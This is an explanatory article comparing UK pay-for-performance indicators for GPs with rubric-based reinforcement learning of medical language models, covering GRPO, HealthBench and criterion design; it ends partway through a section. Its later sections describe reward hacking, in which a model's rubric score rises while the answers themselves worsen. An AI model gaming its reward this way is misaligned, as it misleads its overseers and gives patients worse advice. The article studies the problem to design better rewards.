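# Rubric rewards in medical AI: checklist scores, patient outcomes and the evidence from pay for performance

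## How doctors are paid by indicator and medical models are rewarded by rubric

Pay for performance means paying doctors, practices or hospitals partly by their results on set measures of quality. The United Kingdom has run a large scheme of this kind, the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), since April 2004. It pays general practices for results such as the share of their patients whose blood pressure is under control. Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains a language model by having a second model score its answers against a checklist, or rubric, and then making high-scoring answers more likely. Developers of medical models have used the method since about 2025.

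Nobody can measure everything that makes a doctor's care or a model's medical answer good. The people who design payment schemes and rubrics therefore list things that someone can check, assign a value to each, and use the total to pay doctors or train models.

### The Quality and Outcomes Framework

*Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) describes the scheme's original rules. Up to 25% of a family doctor's income depended on 146 indicators, or measured items. Seventy covered the organisation of the practice and the experience of its patients. The other 76 were clinical: 10 for keeping registers of patients with a given disease, 56 for processes (doing a test or giving a treatment) and 10 for intermediate outcomes (bodily measures such as blood pressure). No clinical indicator measured a patient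 outcome, meaning an illness, a hospital admission or a death.

Each indicator carried a number of points. A practice started earning them once it had met the target for more than a minimum share of its eligible patients, 40% for most indicators, and earned all of them at an upper threshold that varied by indicator. Doctors could exclude unsuitable patients from the count, which was called exception reporting. In 2007 each point was worth £125, adjusted for practice size and disease prevalence. The maximum of 1,000 points came to about £31,000 per doctor.

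Between the two thresholds the payment rises in a straight line. NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) gives the rule:

points earned = points available × (achievement − lower threshold) ÷ (upper threshold − lower threshold)

The indicator for a first measles, mumps and rubella vaccination by 18 months of age is worth up to 18 points, with thresholds of 86% and 96%. A practice that vaccinates 89% of its children is three tenths of the way from the lower threshold to the upper one, so it earns 5.4 points. It would earn nothing at 85%, and the same 18 points at 99% as at 96%.

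For most indicators, software extracts anonymised codes from the practice's electronic records and calculates the result as of 31 March. Nobody observes the consultations. Care that a doctor gave but recorded under a local code does not count. Practices do not routinely submit evidence, but the NHS body that pays them may ask for it or inspect a sample of records.

The scheme has since shrunk. The BMA's *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)* (2026), a page from the doctors' trade union, describes a voluntary annual programme in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The English version for 2026/27 has 43 indicators and 582 points, 437 of them clinical and 145 for public health work such as vaccination and cervical screening. Each point is now worth £227.95, according to *Global sum increases by 5.4% for GP practices in 2026/27* in Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners. Practices can earn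 up to 38 points for controlling blood pressure in patients under 80 with hypertension. Payment starts when 40% of these patients have it controlled and reaches its maximum at 85%, so each extra percentage point in that range is worth about £190 before adjustments.

The indicators now account for roughly 6% of the value of the GP contract. Pulse's *GP contract to include QOF ‘refinements’ and additional points worth £25m* reports that 18 new points for obesity care will cost about £25 million. At that rate, all 582 points would cost about £800 million, and NHS England puts the whole contract at £13,863 million. The 25% figure for 2004 is a share of doctors' income, not contract value, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the incentive is plainly weaker than it was then.

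Under a new rule for three childhood vaccination indicators, NHS England also compares each practice with its own average over the previous two years and awards points by whichever calculation gives more. A practice that rises from 50% to 60% on the measles indicator earns 5 points, but would earn none under the thresholds alone.

### Training a model on a rubric

Reinforcement learning first improved language models in mathematics and programming, where software can check the final answer or run a test. Most medical questions can't be checked this way, so another language model often rates the whole answer from 1 to 10 instead. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) split that rating into separate criteria.

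One question in their training set asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg, whose blood is dangerously acidic, should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150 because a rapid full correction carries its own risks. A language model used the reference answer to write seven criteria for this question and labelled each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In training, these labels have fixed weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively.

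Training repeats one cycle over many such questions:

1. The model under training receives the question, without the rubric, and writes several different answers. Gunjal and colleagues used 16.
2. The grader, a separate language model, reads each answer and returns a verdict on every criterion: met or not met.
3. A program adds up the weights of the met criteria and divides by the total available. The result is the rubric reward, a number between 0 and 1.
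4. An update to the model's parameters makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The table applies the cycle to four hypothetical answers to the bicarbonate question. A plus marks a criterion that the answer meets.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 1.0 | + | + | + | |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | + | | | |
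| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | + | + | | |
| Shows the calculation that leads to 780 mEq | 0.7 | + | + | + | |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | + | + | + | + |
| Reads the base deficit as severe acidosis | 0.3 | + | + | | + |
| Avoids giving the full dose with no warning | 0.9 | + | + | | + |
| **Reward** | | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| **Advantage** | | +1.32 | +0.60 | −0.78 | −1.14 |

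The last row comes from the update rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces it to DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese company DeepSeek. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The group is the set of answers to the same question. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on such update rules, explains that an answer's advantage is positive if it scored above the group's mean and negative if it scored below. The update raises the probability of the words in answers with positive advantages and lowers it for the rest, in small steps. Earlier methods needed a second network to estimate how well the model should do on a question. GRPO uses the group's mean instead.

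The absolute reward therefore matters little. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, whether they are all excellent or all poor, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the model. Answer B never states the dose that the question requires, but its advantage is still positive because C and D earned lower rewards, so the update makes answers like B more common.

### HealthBench and its consensus criteria

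Most experiments on medical rubric training report their results on HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, each ending in a message for the model to answer, and more than 48,000 criteria for grading the answers. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), a paper on cheaper rubrics, 262 physicians contributed to HealthBench over 11 months.

Scoring works in much the same way as the training reward. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes criteria worth between −10 and +10 points each, with negative values for things an answer should not do. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents an open-source version of the test, gives the example of a conversation with a woman who has type 2 diabetes and fears needles. Four positive criteria (the reason for insulin, safety monitoring, her fear of needles, and advice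 to consult her doctor on dosing) add up to 22 points. An answer loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation. An answer that meets all four positive criteria and has neither fault scores 22 out of 22, but the same answer with an invented fact would score 14 out of 22, or 64%. The model's overall score is the average over all conversations.

Rubric scores are an imperfect measure of medical skill. Inspect Evals reproduces OpenAI's human baselines, in which physicians writing without AI help scored 13%, compared with 60% for OpenAI's model o3. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on a Chinese test with 30 criteria per case, where physicians' answers met about 10 on average. A likelier explanation than poor medical knowledge is that a rubric gives credit for what an answer contains, and busy doctors write down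 less than a language model does.

Most of HealthBench's criteria apply to a single conversation. The others are 34 consensus criteria, which recur across conversations and describe behaviour that physicians agreed on. *RubricsTree* (2026), a paper on evaluating personal health assistants, gives emergency referral, responding properly under uncertainty and avoiding unsafe advice as examples. Inspect Evals counts 3,671 conversations in the consensus subset. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, used the criteria from 3,474 HealthBench conversations. Of those 41,180 criteria, 6,152 (about 15%) were consensus criteria.

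*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), an experiment on small medical models, uses this division to measure two things separately. Coverage is the score on the case-specific criteria, the kind that training rewards. Appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria, which are kept out of training and test whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular user. *RubricsTree* describes training on the consensus subset because its criteria are clear and graders agree on them. That makes the subset a sensible choice for a reward, but a developer who trains on it can no longer use it as an independent check.

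### What rubric rewards achieved

In their main medical experiment, Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on about 20,000 medical questions with an average of 7.5 criteria each. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. The researchers tried the rubric in two forms. In one, the grader judged every criterion and a program computed the weighted sum. In the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. For comparison, they trained the same model on overall marks from 1 to 10 that the grader gave without a rubric.

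On HealthBench, the best rubric method beat a single overall mark given without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms, enough to raise a score of 20% to about 26%. This method gave each answer one overall mark with the rubric in view, and it did better than a weighted sum of the rubric's criteria. Criteria written for each question did better than a generic checklist used for all of them.

A smaller experiment helps show where the gain comes from. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

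| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, grader compares with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric adds 12 points to the plain overall mark, but showing the grader a good answer without a rubric adds nearly 8. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the grader expert knowledge to mark against, with the checklist form adding a few points more. Criteria written by a model with a reference answer did about as well as criteria written by physicians, which are far more expensive.

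Two features of the design limit what the result shows about medicine. GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and evaluation, so any answer it marks too generously would gain in both. HealthBench is also a rubric test, so the result shows that training on rubrics raises rubric scores on new conversations, but does not show that it improves medical advice. The evidence from outside rubrics comes from GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, on which the corresponding gain was up to 7%.

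### How far the comparison holds

Item by item, the two mechanisms line up well.

| | QOF | Rubric training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What receives a mark | A practice's care of a group of patients over a set period | One answer to one question |
| Single item | Indicator | Criterion |
| Value of the item | Points | Weight |
| Credit for an item | Sliding scale between two thresholds | Usually all or nothing |
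| Range of items | The same list for every practice | Usually a new list for each question |
| Evidence | Coded patient record | Text of the answer |
| Who decides | Software, with occasional inspection | Grader |
| What follows | A payment settled once a year | An update after every batch of answers |

GRPO measures a model against its own recent performance, so the standard rises as the model improves. In this respect it resembles the 2026 vaccination rule, which also measures improvement from a recent baseline, more than the fixed thresholds of 2004.

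Doctors paid by indicator differ in motive from models rewarded by rubric, because money is only one of a doctor's reasons to act. Doran and colleagues tracked 42 clinical activities in 148 English practices and found that performance improved significantly on 32 of them between 2000 and 2003, before the scheme existed. Professional standards, new guidelines or earlier policies were evidently already improving performance. They also list a decline in professionalism among the risks of paying by target, a risk that applies only to people who have professional motives to begin with.

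Rubric training optimizes only the reward and, in some cases, a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Standard GRPO includes this penalty, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports training without it in the main runs. The starting model may already have good habits, such as putting an urgent instruction first, but the reward does nothing to preserve a habit that no criterion credits.

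Another difference is that doctors have limited time. The time they spend on an indicator is taken from other work, so the obvious worry about the QOF is that they will neglect whatever earns no points. A language model can add another paragraph without dropping anything, up to a limit on length. The rubric-trained model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* wrote four times as much as its base model, and the important sentence may be buried in the middle of such a long answer.

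A model also gets far more attempts at earning its reward than a general practice does. A run in that study had 300 steps, each with 64 questions and 8 answers per question, or about 154,000 graded answers. A general practice receives one QOF settlement a year. However, a practice manager can read the rules and plan around them, while the model never sees the rubric during training. The model arrives at ways of raising its reward through trial and selection, which can explain its behaviour without any intention to cheat.

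For these reasons, the QOF record is better evidence about which measures make good targets than about how strongly a model will respond to them. An indicator that has little to do with patients' health is a bad target for both doctors and models, but the differences in motive and number of attempts are grounds for expecting a model to optimize for it more strongly than a doctor would.

The resulting failure is usually called reward hacking, which means raising the reward while moving away from what its designers wanted it to represent. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. The grader may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, for instance by accepting "see a doctor if you are worried" where the criterion requires an instruction to call an ambulance. Or the grader may judge every criterion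 correctly while the rubric omits something important, such as brevity or a warning against needless tests, so that an answer can score higher while getting worse. The reward rises in both cases, just as it does when answers improve, so only a measurement from outside the reward can tell them apart. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used the consensus criteria for this purpose and found that coverage rose during training while appropriateness fell below the base model's level.

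## Choosing criteria that stand for a benefit to patients

Designing a rubric starts with choosing its criteria. Each criterion rests on the assumption that patients do better when an answer meets it. Training raises the score whether or not that assumption is true, so the designer has to examine it before training starts. The designers of the QOF made the same assumption about their clinical indicators, and researchers have since had twenty years to test it.

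### What payment changed in general practice

*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, BMJ, 2025) is a systematic review of 30 studies that measured quality of care consistently before and after an incentive began or ended. Its main analysis uses figures from 11 of them. To enter that analysis, a study needed at least three measurements before the change and three after it, because with only one on each side, researchers could not tell an effect of payment from an improvement that was already under way.

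This method, interrupted time series analysis, fits a line to the measurements taken before payment began, extends it past that date, and treats the gap between the line and the actual results as the effect. Suppose that 70%, 73% and 76% of patients received a test in the three years before the incentive. The line predicts 79% after one year of the incentive and 85% after three. If the actual figures are 85% and 86%, the effect is 6 points at one year and only 1 point at three, even though the share of patients getting the test has risen.

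The real results look much like this invented example. At one year, the median effect across 83 indicators was 6.1 percentage points, and 74 of the 83 were above their predicted level. At three years, the median across 72 indicators was 0.7 points, and only 40 were above their predicted level. The reviewers report medians because they thought the indicators were too varied to share a single true effect. The table gives the median for each type of indicator and, in brackets, the range covering the middle half.

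| Type of indicator | Example | Effect at one year (points) | Effect at three years (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple process | Recording blood pressure | +5.8 (2.2 to 13.8) | +0.6 (−2.8 to 5.7) |
| Complex process | Diabetic eye screening | +24.3 (13.8 to 31.0) | +10.1 (−2.0 to 18.3) |
| Intermediate outcome | Controlled blood pressure | +2.6 (0.4 to 5.3) | −0.7 (−4.9 to 0.4) |
| Treatment or immunisation | Flu vaccination | +3.8 (0.6 to 7.6) | +3.2 (0.4 to 8.6) |
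| All indicators | | +6.1 (1.9 to 14.6) | +0.7 (−2.1 to 8.9) |

A doctor can carry out a simple process in any consultation, while a complex one usually needs a separate arrangement. Payment had the largest effect on complex processes, where a practice could improve its results by organising the work. It had the smallest effect on intermediate outcomes, which also depend on the patient's body and habits. Intermediate outcomes are arguably the closest of the four types to what patients care about.

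Payment also added less to indicators that were already high in the year before it began, with a correlation of −0.77 at one year. An indicator that 95% of patients already meet has little room to improve.

The three-year figures may be too pessimistic. They assume that care would have kept improving at its old pace without payment, which is doubtful for an indicator nearing 100%. Ho and colleagues left out the three-year estimate wherever the projected trend passed 100%, but the assumption becomes doubtful before that point. The drop in recorded quality when payment stopped also counts in favour of the incentives.

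Another bias works in the opposite direction, because QOF rules count patients with no blood pressure reading as uncontrolled. A practice that merely takes more readings will therefore appear to control more patients' blood pressure. Some of the small first-year gain in intermediate outcomes may come from better record-keeping.

### Deaths and hospital admissions

No clinical indicator in the original scheme measured deaths, so researchers had to look for an effect on deaths in national statistics. *The role of the Quality and Outcomes Framework* (Forbes, Marchand and colleagues, 2017) summarises a study by Ryan and colleagues (2016), which compared UK deaths from the chronic diseases that the QOF covers with those in 27 other high-income countries between 1994 and 2010. The study used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble the UK before the scheme began.

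Deaths from these diseases fell in all the countries. In the UK they were 3.7 per 100,000 lower than the comparison predicted, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.2 lower to 0.8 higher. This is consistent with no effect, but also with a modest benefit.

Forbes and colleagues found this surprising, because good evidence supports the treatments behind the indicators. They suggest that income, housing and air quality may affect deaths more than medical care does, that treatments work less well in ordinary practice than in trials, and that care outside the scheme may matter more. The BMJ review suggests a simpler explanation. If payment added less than one point to the typical indicator after three years, few additional patients received anything that could have saved their lives. We therefore can't tell from the mortality result whether the indicators were badly chosen or the payments changed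 too little care.

The evidence on emergency admissions is more favourable. Harrison and colleagues (2014) studied admissions across all English practices for conditions where good primary care can keep people out of hospital. According to Ho and colleagues, admissions for the conditions in the QOF fell by 2.7% in its first year relative to admissions for the other conditions, and by 7.7% by the third. These falls were only relative, as emergency admissions as a whole rose by 34%. Santos, Rice and Gravelle (2020), in *Patterns of emergency admissions for ambulatory care sensitive conditions*, found that the gap lasted, with the adjusted admission ratio falling by 20% for QOF conditions between 2004 and 2017 and rising by 4.7% for the whole group of preventable conditions.

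The cause is still uncertain. Coronary heart disease accounted for most of the difference that Harrison and colleagues found, but the QOF was only one of several programmes to improve care for the disease in those years, and medical technology was also changing. Because the study compared different diseases, anything else that reduced admissions for heart disease after 2004 would look like an effect of the QOF.

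Comparing practices with one another is even less reliable. In *Does the quality and outcomes framework reduce psychiatric admissions*, Gutacker, Mason and colleagues (2015) used five years of data from 8,234 practices. Practices that reviewed more of their patients with serious mental illness each year had more psychiatric admissions, although the researchers had expected fewer. Each extra percentage point of patients reviewed was associated with 0.19% more admissions. The reviews may have uncovered patients who needed hospital care, or practices may have reviewed patients after a hospital stay. The indicator may also be a poor measure of good care.

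The evidence on quality of life is similarly unclear. Xiao, Núñez-Elvira and Kristensen (2025), in *How does the quality of outcomes framework impact*, found that patients with diabetes reported slightly better health in practices with higher QOF scores. The association was never statistically significant in models that used only each practice's own changes over time, but scores changed so little over the three years that these models had little variation from which to estimate it.

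A smaller scheme had a better result. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Local Primary Care Incentive Scheme* (Khedmati Morasae, Rose and colleagues, 2021) studied a local programme that began in one north-western English city in 2011. Emergency admissions fell by 19 per 1,000 people relative to a matched population elsewhere, and by more in disadvantaged groups. So payment by indicator can coincide with a real improvement, although one city is weak evidence for a general rule.

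### Hospital schemes and the value of a control group

It is easier to test whether hospital schemes affect deaths, because many hospital patients are seriously ill. The Advancing Quality scheme began in October 2008 in every hospital in north-west England. According to *Examination of the Synthetic Control Method for Evaluating Health Policies*, hospitals reported 28 measures of care in five areas, including pneumonia, heart failure and heart attacks. In the first year, hospitals ranked in the top half received bonuses worth 2% to 4% of their revenue.

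*Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives* reports that Sutton and colleagues (2012) found a fall in mortality of 0.88 percentage points over the first 18 months of a payment scheme, among patients with the conditions that earned bonuses. This is one of the few findings that link a payment scheme to fewer deaths.

The figure comes from a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the change in a control group from the change in the group under study:

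effect = (after − before, in the scheme) − (after − before, elsewhere)

Suppose mortality falls from 20.0% to 18.0% in the scheme's hospitals and from 20.0% to 18.9% in the others. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the full 2.0-point fall to the scheme. Judging by the other hospitals, mortality would probably have fallen by 1.1 points anyway, which leaves 0.9 points attributable to the scheme.

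The correction matters because hospital mortality was falling steeply throughout England, so almost any scheme that began then would have seemed to save lives. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* (Jacques, Fotheringham and colleagues, 2013) found that a national index of deaths, adjusted for the mix of patients, fell by 24% in about five years.

Even a control group helps only if outcomes in the two groups would have changed in parallel without the scheme. *History Bias, Study Design, and the Unfulfilled Promise of Pay-for-Performance Policies*, a critique of research on such schemes, objects that mortality was already declining and that the two groups did not clearly differ. It also cites a longer follow-up from 2014 which found that the early gain did not last, a result that an evaluation ending at 18 months would have missed.

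The Premier demonstration, the American scheme that used the same kind of bonus, had no such early success. It paid hospitals for the quality of their care of Medicare patients. An analysis by Ryan (2009), included in the systematic review *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, found no significant effect on deaths within 30 days from heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia or heart bypass surgery. *Combined impact of Medicare’s hospital pay for performance programs* reports that three later Medicare schemes also brought no consistent improvement in quality and safety measures across 14 states.

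Random assignment removes most of these doubts. In *From Volume to Value*, Alrashed, Alobaidli and Alauddin (2026) reviewed ten randomised trials of payments in primary care, including some payments to patients. The payments often improved processes such as screening and prescribing, but improved patients' health less consistently. In one trial, incentives raised attendance at a diabetes prevention programme without increasing overall weight loss. There were exceptions, including a trial in which payment improved blood pressure control. All ten trials had some weakness that could have biased their results.

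### Smoking advice and blood sugar

One of the ten trials paid clinics to address smoking. The clinics identified more tobacco users, but the payments had a limited effect on quitting. The history of a similar indicator in the QOF shows where a well-supported criterion can fail.

The indicator was the percentage of patients with coronary heart disease who smoke and whose notes recorded an offer of advice on stopping within the last 15 months. The case for it looks strong. Smoking causes disease, and Coleman (2010), in *Do financial incentives for delivering health promotion counselling work?*, writes that trials in many settings have shown unequivocally that brief advice from a doctor helps patients to stop. For the indicator to help anyone, four things have to be true:

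- An entry in the notes means that the doctor gave advice.
- The advice resembles the kind that worked in the trials.
- Some patients who receive it stop smoking.
- Those who stop are healthier as a result.

The trials support the last two. The payment depended on the first, which they did not test.

Coleman drew on the records of more than four million patients. Over the year before the scheme began, when practices already knew what it would reward, doctors nearly tripled the rate at which they recorded advice to quit smoking, and the rate stayed high through the following year. Prescriptions for nicotine replacement and for bupropion, a drug that helps people to stop, did not rise. About 20% of smokers intend to try stopping soon, so a real tripling of advice should have produced at least some extra prescriptions.

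Most likely, doctors started writing down advice they had always given, or recorded even the briefest mention of smoking. An earlier experiment supports this explanation. Giving patients questionnaires about smoking in waiting rooms doubled the amount of advice that doctors recorded but didn't change the amount they gave. The evidence from prescriptions is indirect, since people can quit without medication. Coleman proposed rewarding doctors for prescribing effective treatment to smokers who are motivated to quit, because prescriptions are recorded automatically and usually require a conversation first.

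For contrast, Coleman cites the blood sugar indicator as a good one. It rewarded practices for the share of patients with diabetes whose latest HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 7.5% or less. Laboratory results enter the record automatically, so a doctor can't meet the target just by writing a note.

The indicator's weak point is that a lower HbA1c does not always mean better health. Researchers in the ACCORD trial randomly assigned more than 10,000 people with type 2 diabetes to intensive or standard control of blood sugar. They stopped the intensive treatment early, in 2008, because more patients in that group had died. The intensive group aimed for an HbA1c below 6%, well under the QOF's figure, so the trial does not show that the indicator was harmful. But "7.5% or less" gives the same credit for 7.4% as for a figure below 6% that a frail patient reaches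 on several drugs.

Rubrics avoid the particular fault of the smoking indicator, because a model's answer is both the record and the advice, so a grader can check whether it tells the user to stop smoking. It is less certain what the user will do after reading it. The trials tested doctors speaking to their own patients, and written advice from a model may have much less effect.

### Who writes the criteria in a rubric

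Physicians wrote HealthBench's case-specific criteria. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, reports that they worked in 60 countries and 26 specialties. Few developers have the resources to repeat that effort for a training set, so most have a language model write some or all of the criteria.

In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Linus and colleagues (2025) had a language model write all the new criteria. For each new medical dialogue, their ORBIT system searches HealthBench for similar conversations and criteria, which the model uses as examples. The system uses no medical reference work. Training with ORBIT on about 2,000 dialogues raised a four-billion-parameter model's score from 7.0 to 27.5 on HealthBench Hard, the test's 1,000 most difficult conversations. The researchers kept those conversations out of the examples.

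ORBIT then filters the criteria by difficulty. The model under training answers each question several times, and the system discards any criterion that nearly all the answers meet, because it provides little training signal. This makes sense for training but ignores how much a criterion benefits patients. If the model almost always tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance, the filter removes that criterion, and the model is no longer rewarded for the most important sentence in its answer.

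Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, added physicians to the process. Their HealthRubrics dataset covers 7,034 medical questions that people had put to chatbots, each with two answers. They built each rubric in four steps:

1. Three physicians chose the better answer. They were unanimous on 55% of the questions, and the majority decided the rest.
2. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, read the question, both answers and the physicians' choice, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria.
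3. A physician marked errors, unclear wording and omissions.
4. A second physician checked the changes, and the rubric went back for another round if the two disagreed. About three quarters passed in the first round.

The work took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost $15,173, or a little over five minutes and about $2.16 per question. Five minutes is enough to spot a mistake or a missing warning, but hardly enough to look up the evidence for a dozen criteria. The drafting instructions call for safety, factuality, handling of uncertainty, completeness and clarity, but not for evidence to support each criterion.

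Lyu and colleagues trained the same small model on the drafts and on the revised rubrics. They also tried criteria that GPT-5.1 derived from 119 general principles, which the team had drawn from the revised rubrics. LLMEval-Med is a separate medical test based on patient records and scenarios from experts.

| Criteria used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med, reasoning | LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics |
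| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| Model's drafts | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Derived from the 119 principles | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |

Physician revision added about four points on HealthBench and seven on reasoning. Lyu and colleagues say it made safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but the unrevised drafts scored higher on safety and ethics. The principles did as well as direct revision on HealthBench and can be used to generate criteria for new questions without taking more of physicians' time. Like the earlier HealthBench results, these scores do not show whether any of the criteria benefit patients.

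### Consensus, guidelines and trials

Physicians can agree on a criterion that no trial supports. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, criticise HealthBench for relying on expert opinion over stronger clinical evidence. They argue that this can build regional habits and individual quirks into a model, and that the harm is greatest in poorer countries, where neglected tropical diseases and local guidelines matter more. They propose linking each criterion to a dated guideline and giving more weight to criteria with better evidence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the team ran no evaluation of this proposal. Nobody has shown that a model trained on a reward built this way gives better advice.

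Physicians also agree less often than the word "consensus" implies. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) examined 5,105 cases in which two clinicians judged whether a HealthBench answer was factually accurate. The two disagreed in 1,258 cases, about a quarter. Disagreement is less of a problem for HealthBench's consensus criteria. Physicians' agreement on those criteria led *RubricsTree* to train on them and makes them reliable to mark, but it does not show that meeting them helps patients.

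Some criteria written by physicians rest on more than opinion. Kaul and Khurshid also analysed HealthBench Professional, a later test built from clinicians' own conversations with a model, and found that about 86% of its criteria on clinical facts or decisions matched a passage in a guideline or similar document. They see this as a weakness because doctors in large studies follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time, sometimes for good reasons. They suspect that clinicians who write criteria rely on official documents and leave out what they know from practice.

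One of their examples is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen legs. OpenEvidence, an AI service that cites medical literature, followed guidelines and recommended a higher dose of furosemide, a drug that removes fluid. But the swelling was a side effect of diltiazem, another of her drugs. Her physician replaced the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and treated her successfully. A single case can't show how often this happens, but a criterion that rewarded more furosemide would have been wrong for her even though it was based on a guideline.

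Guidelines also mix strong evidence with weak, and they vary by place and date. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built at Google from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that relies on expert opinion where evidence is scarce. Differences between its US and international editions supplied 731 scenarios, and recent updates to 140 topics supplied another 630. A criterion taken from a guideline should therefore specify the guideline's country and date.

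Some developers cite the evidence in the rubric itself. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that breaks a lung cancer question down into patient group, treatment, alternative and outcome, then searches guidelines and related papers and writes criteria with citations. The program labels what an answer should contain as must-have, should-have or nice-to-have, and grades possible errors by the harm they could do. The must-have to nice-to-have labels rank how much an answer needs an item, so a must-have can still rest on weak evidence.

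*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) marks whether an answer conveys how certain the evidence is, using GRADE, a standard system that rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. An answer should state high-certainty findings plainly and use "probably" for moderate certainty, "may" for low and "very uncertain" for very low. It loses three points if it overstates the certainty by more than one level or presents the effect as proven. The rubrics are the author's drafts and physicians have not yet reviewed them, but the idea would suit a training reward because a designer could keep a criterion on a poorly studied treatment without teaching the model to sound sure of it.

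Criteria based directly on what happened to patients are very rare. Among 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, Kaul and Khurshid found 16 that concerned treatment, relied on real outcomes and could be reused by anyone. For now, designers must rely mostly on trials of the treatments that a model recommends.

### Sorting criteria by their evidence

The following procedure applies the lesson of the smoking indicator to a rubric. Nobody has validated it. It takes a few minutes per criterion if the evidence is easy to find.

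1. **Split the criterion** until it makes one demand. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used a language model to look for flaws in HealthBench Professional, and it flagged 29.6% of the criteria for bundling several demands together. The parts may differ in their evidence. The share depends heavily on which model does the checking.
2. **Write out how it helps**, from the words in the answer, through what the reader does, to what happens to the patient.
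3. **Find the weakest step** and the best evidence for it. Note the source, country and date.
4. **Assign a group.** *Outcome*: trials show that the recommended action improves patients' lives or health. *Intermediate*: the evidence stops at a test result or bodily measure. *Consensus*: experts agree, without trials. *Unsupported*: nobody can say how meeting the criterion would help.
5. **Keep, rewrite or remove it.**

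Some criteria don't need evidence that they improve health. *Health-SCORE* includes one that forbids inventing clinical information about the user, and honesty is reason enough to keep it. Criteria that require courtesy or respect for a patient's wishes don't need that evidence either.

The table shows the procedure applied to five criteria. The first two adapt QOF indicators, the next two come from *Health-SCORE*, and the last is from the bicarbonate question in the previous section.

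| Criterion | Weakest step | Group | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advises a user who smokes to stop | Whether the user acts on written advice | Outcome | Rewrite: also offer a specific treatment or service |
| Recommends an HbA1c of 7.5% or less | From the blood test to the patient's health | Intermediate | Rewrite: fit the target to the patient and warn against going too low |
| Indicates high risk and implies urgent action | Whether the user understands the hint | Consensus | Rewrite: say plainly whom to call, and when |
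| Follows the latest clinical guidelines | Unknown until someone names the recommendation | None yet | Replace with the recommendation, its country and its date |
| Shows the calculation that leads to 780 mEq | From the arithmetic to the right dose | Unsupported | Remove |

The urgent-action criterion shows why the groups should not be treated as a ranking of importance. No ethics committee would let researchers withhold an ambulance from half of a group of people with suspected heart attacks, so there will never be trial evidence for the instruction to call one. Consensus is enough to justify rewarding that instruction, because the reasoning behind it is short and leaving it out may lead to a death. Consensus is a weaker reason to reward a routine blood test in a healthy person, where a false alarm can do harm.

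The calculation criterion is the hardest to give up, because showing the calculation looks like a sign of competence and a doctor could use the working to check the arithmetic. But an answer can show the calculation perfectly and then recommend the full 780 mEq, which the patient should not receive all at once. Hypothetical answer C in the previous section did this without a warning and scored 0.45, while answer D avoided the error and scored 0.36. Without the calculation criterion, C drops to last place with 0.37, and D scores 0.41.

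## Combining criteria into one reward

Most rubric training turns the grader's verdicts into one number with a weighted sum:

reward = sum of (weight × verdict) over all criteria ÷ sum of the positive weights

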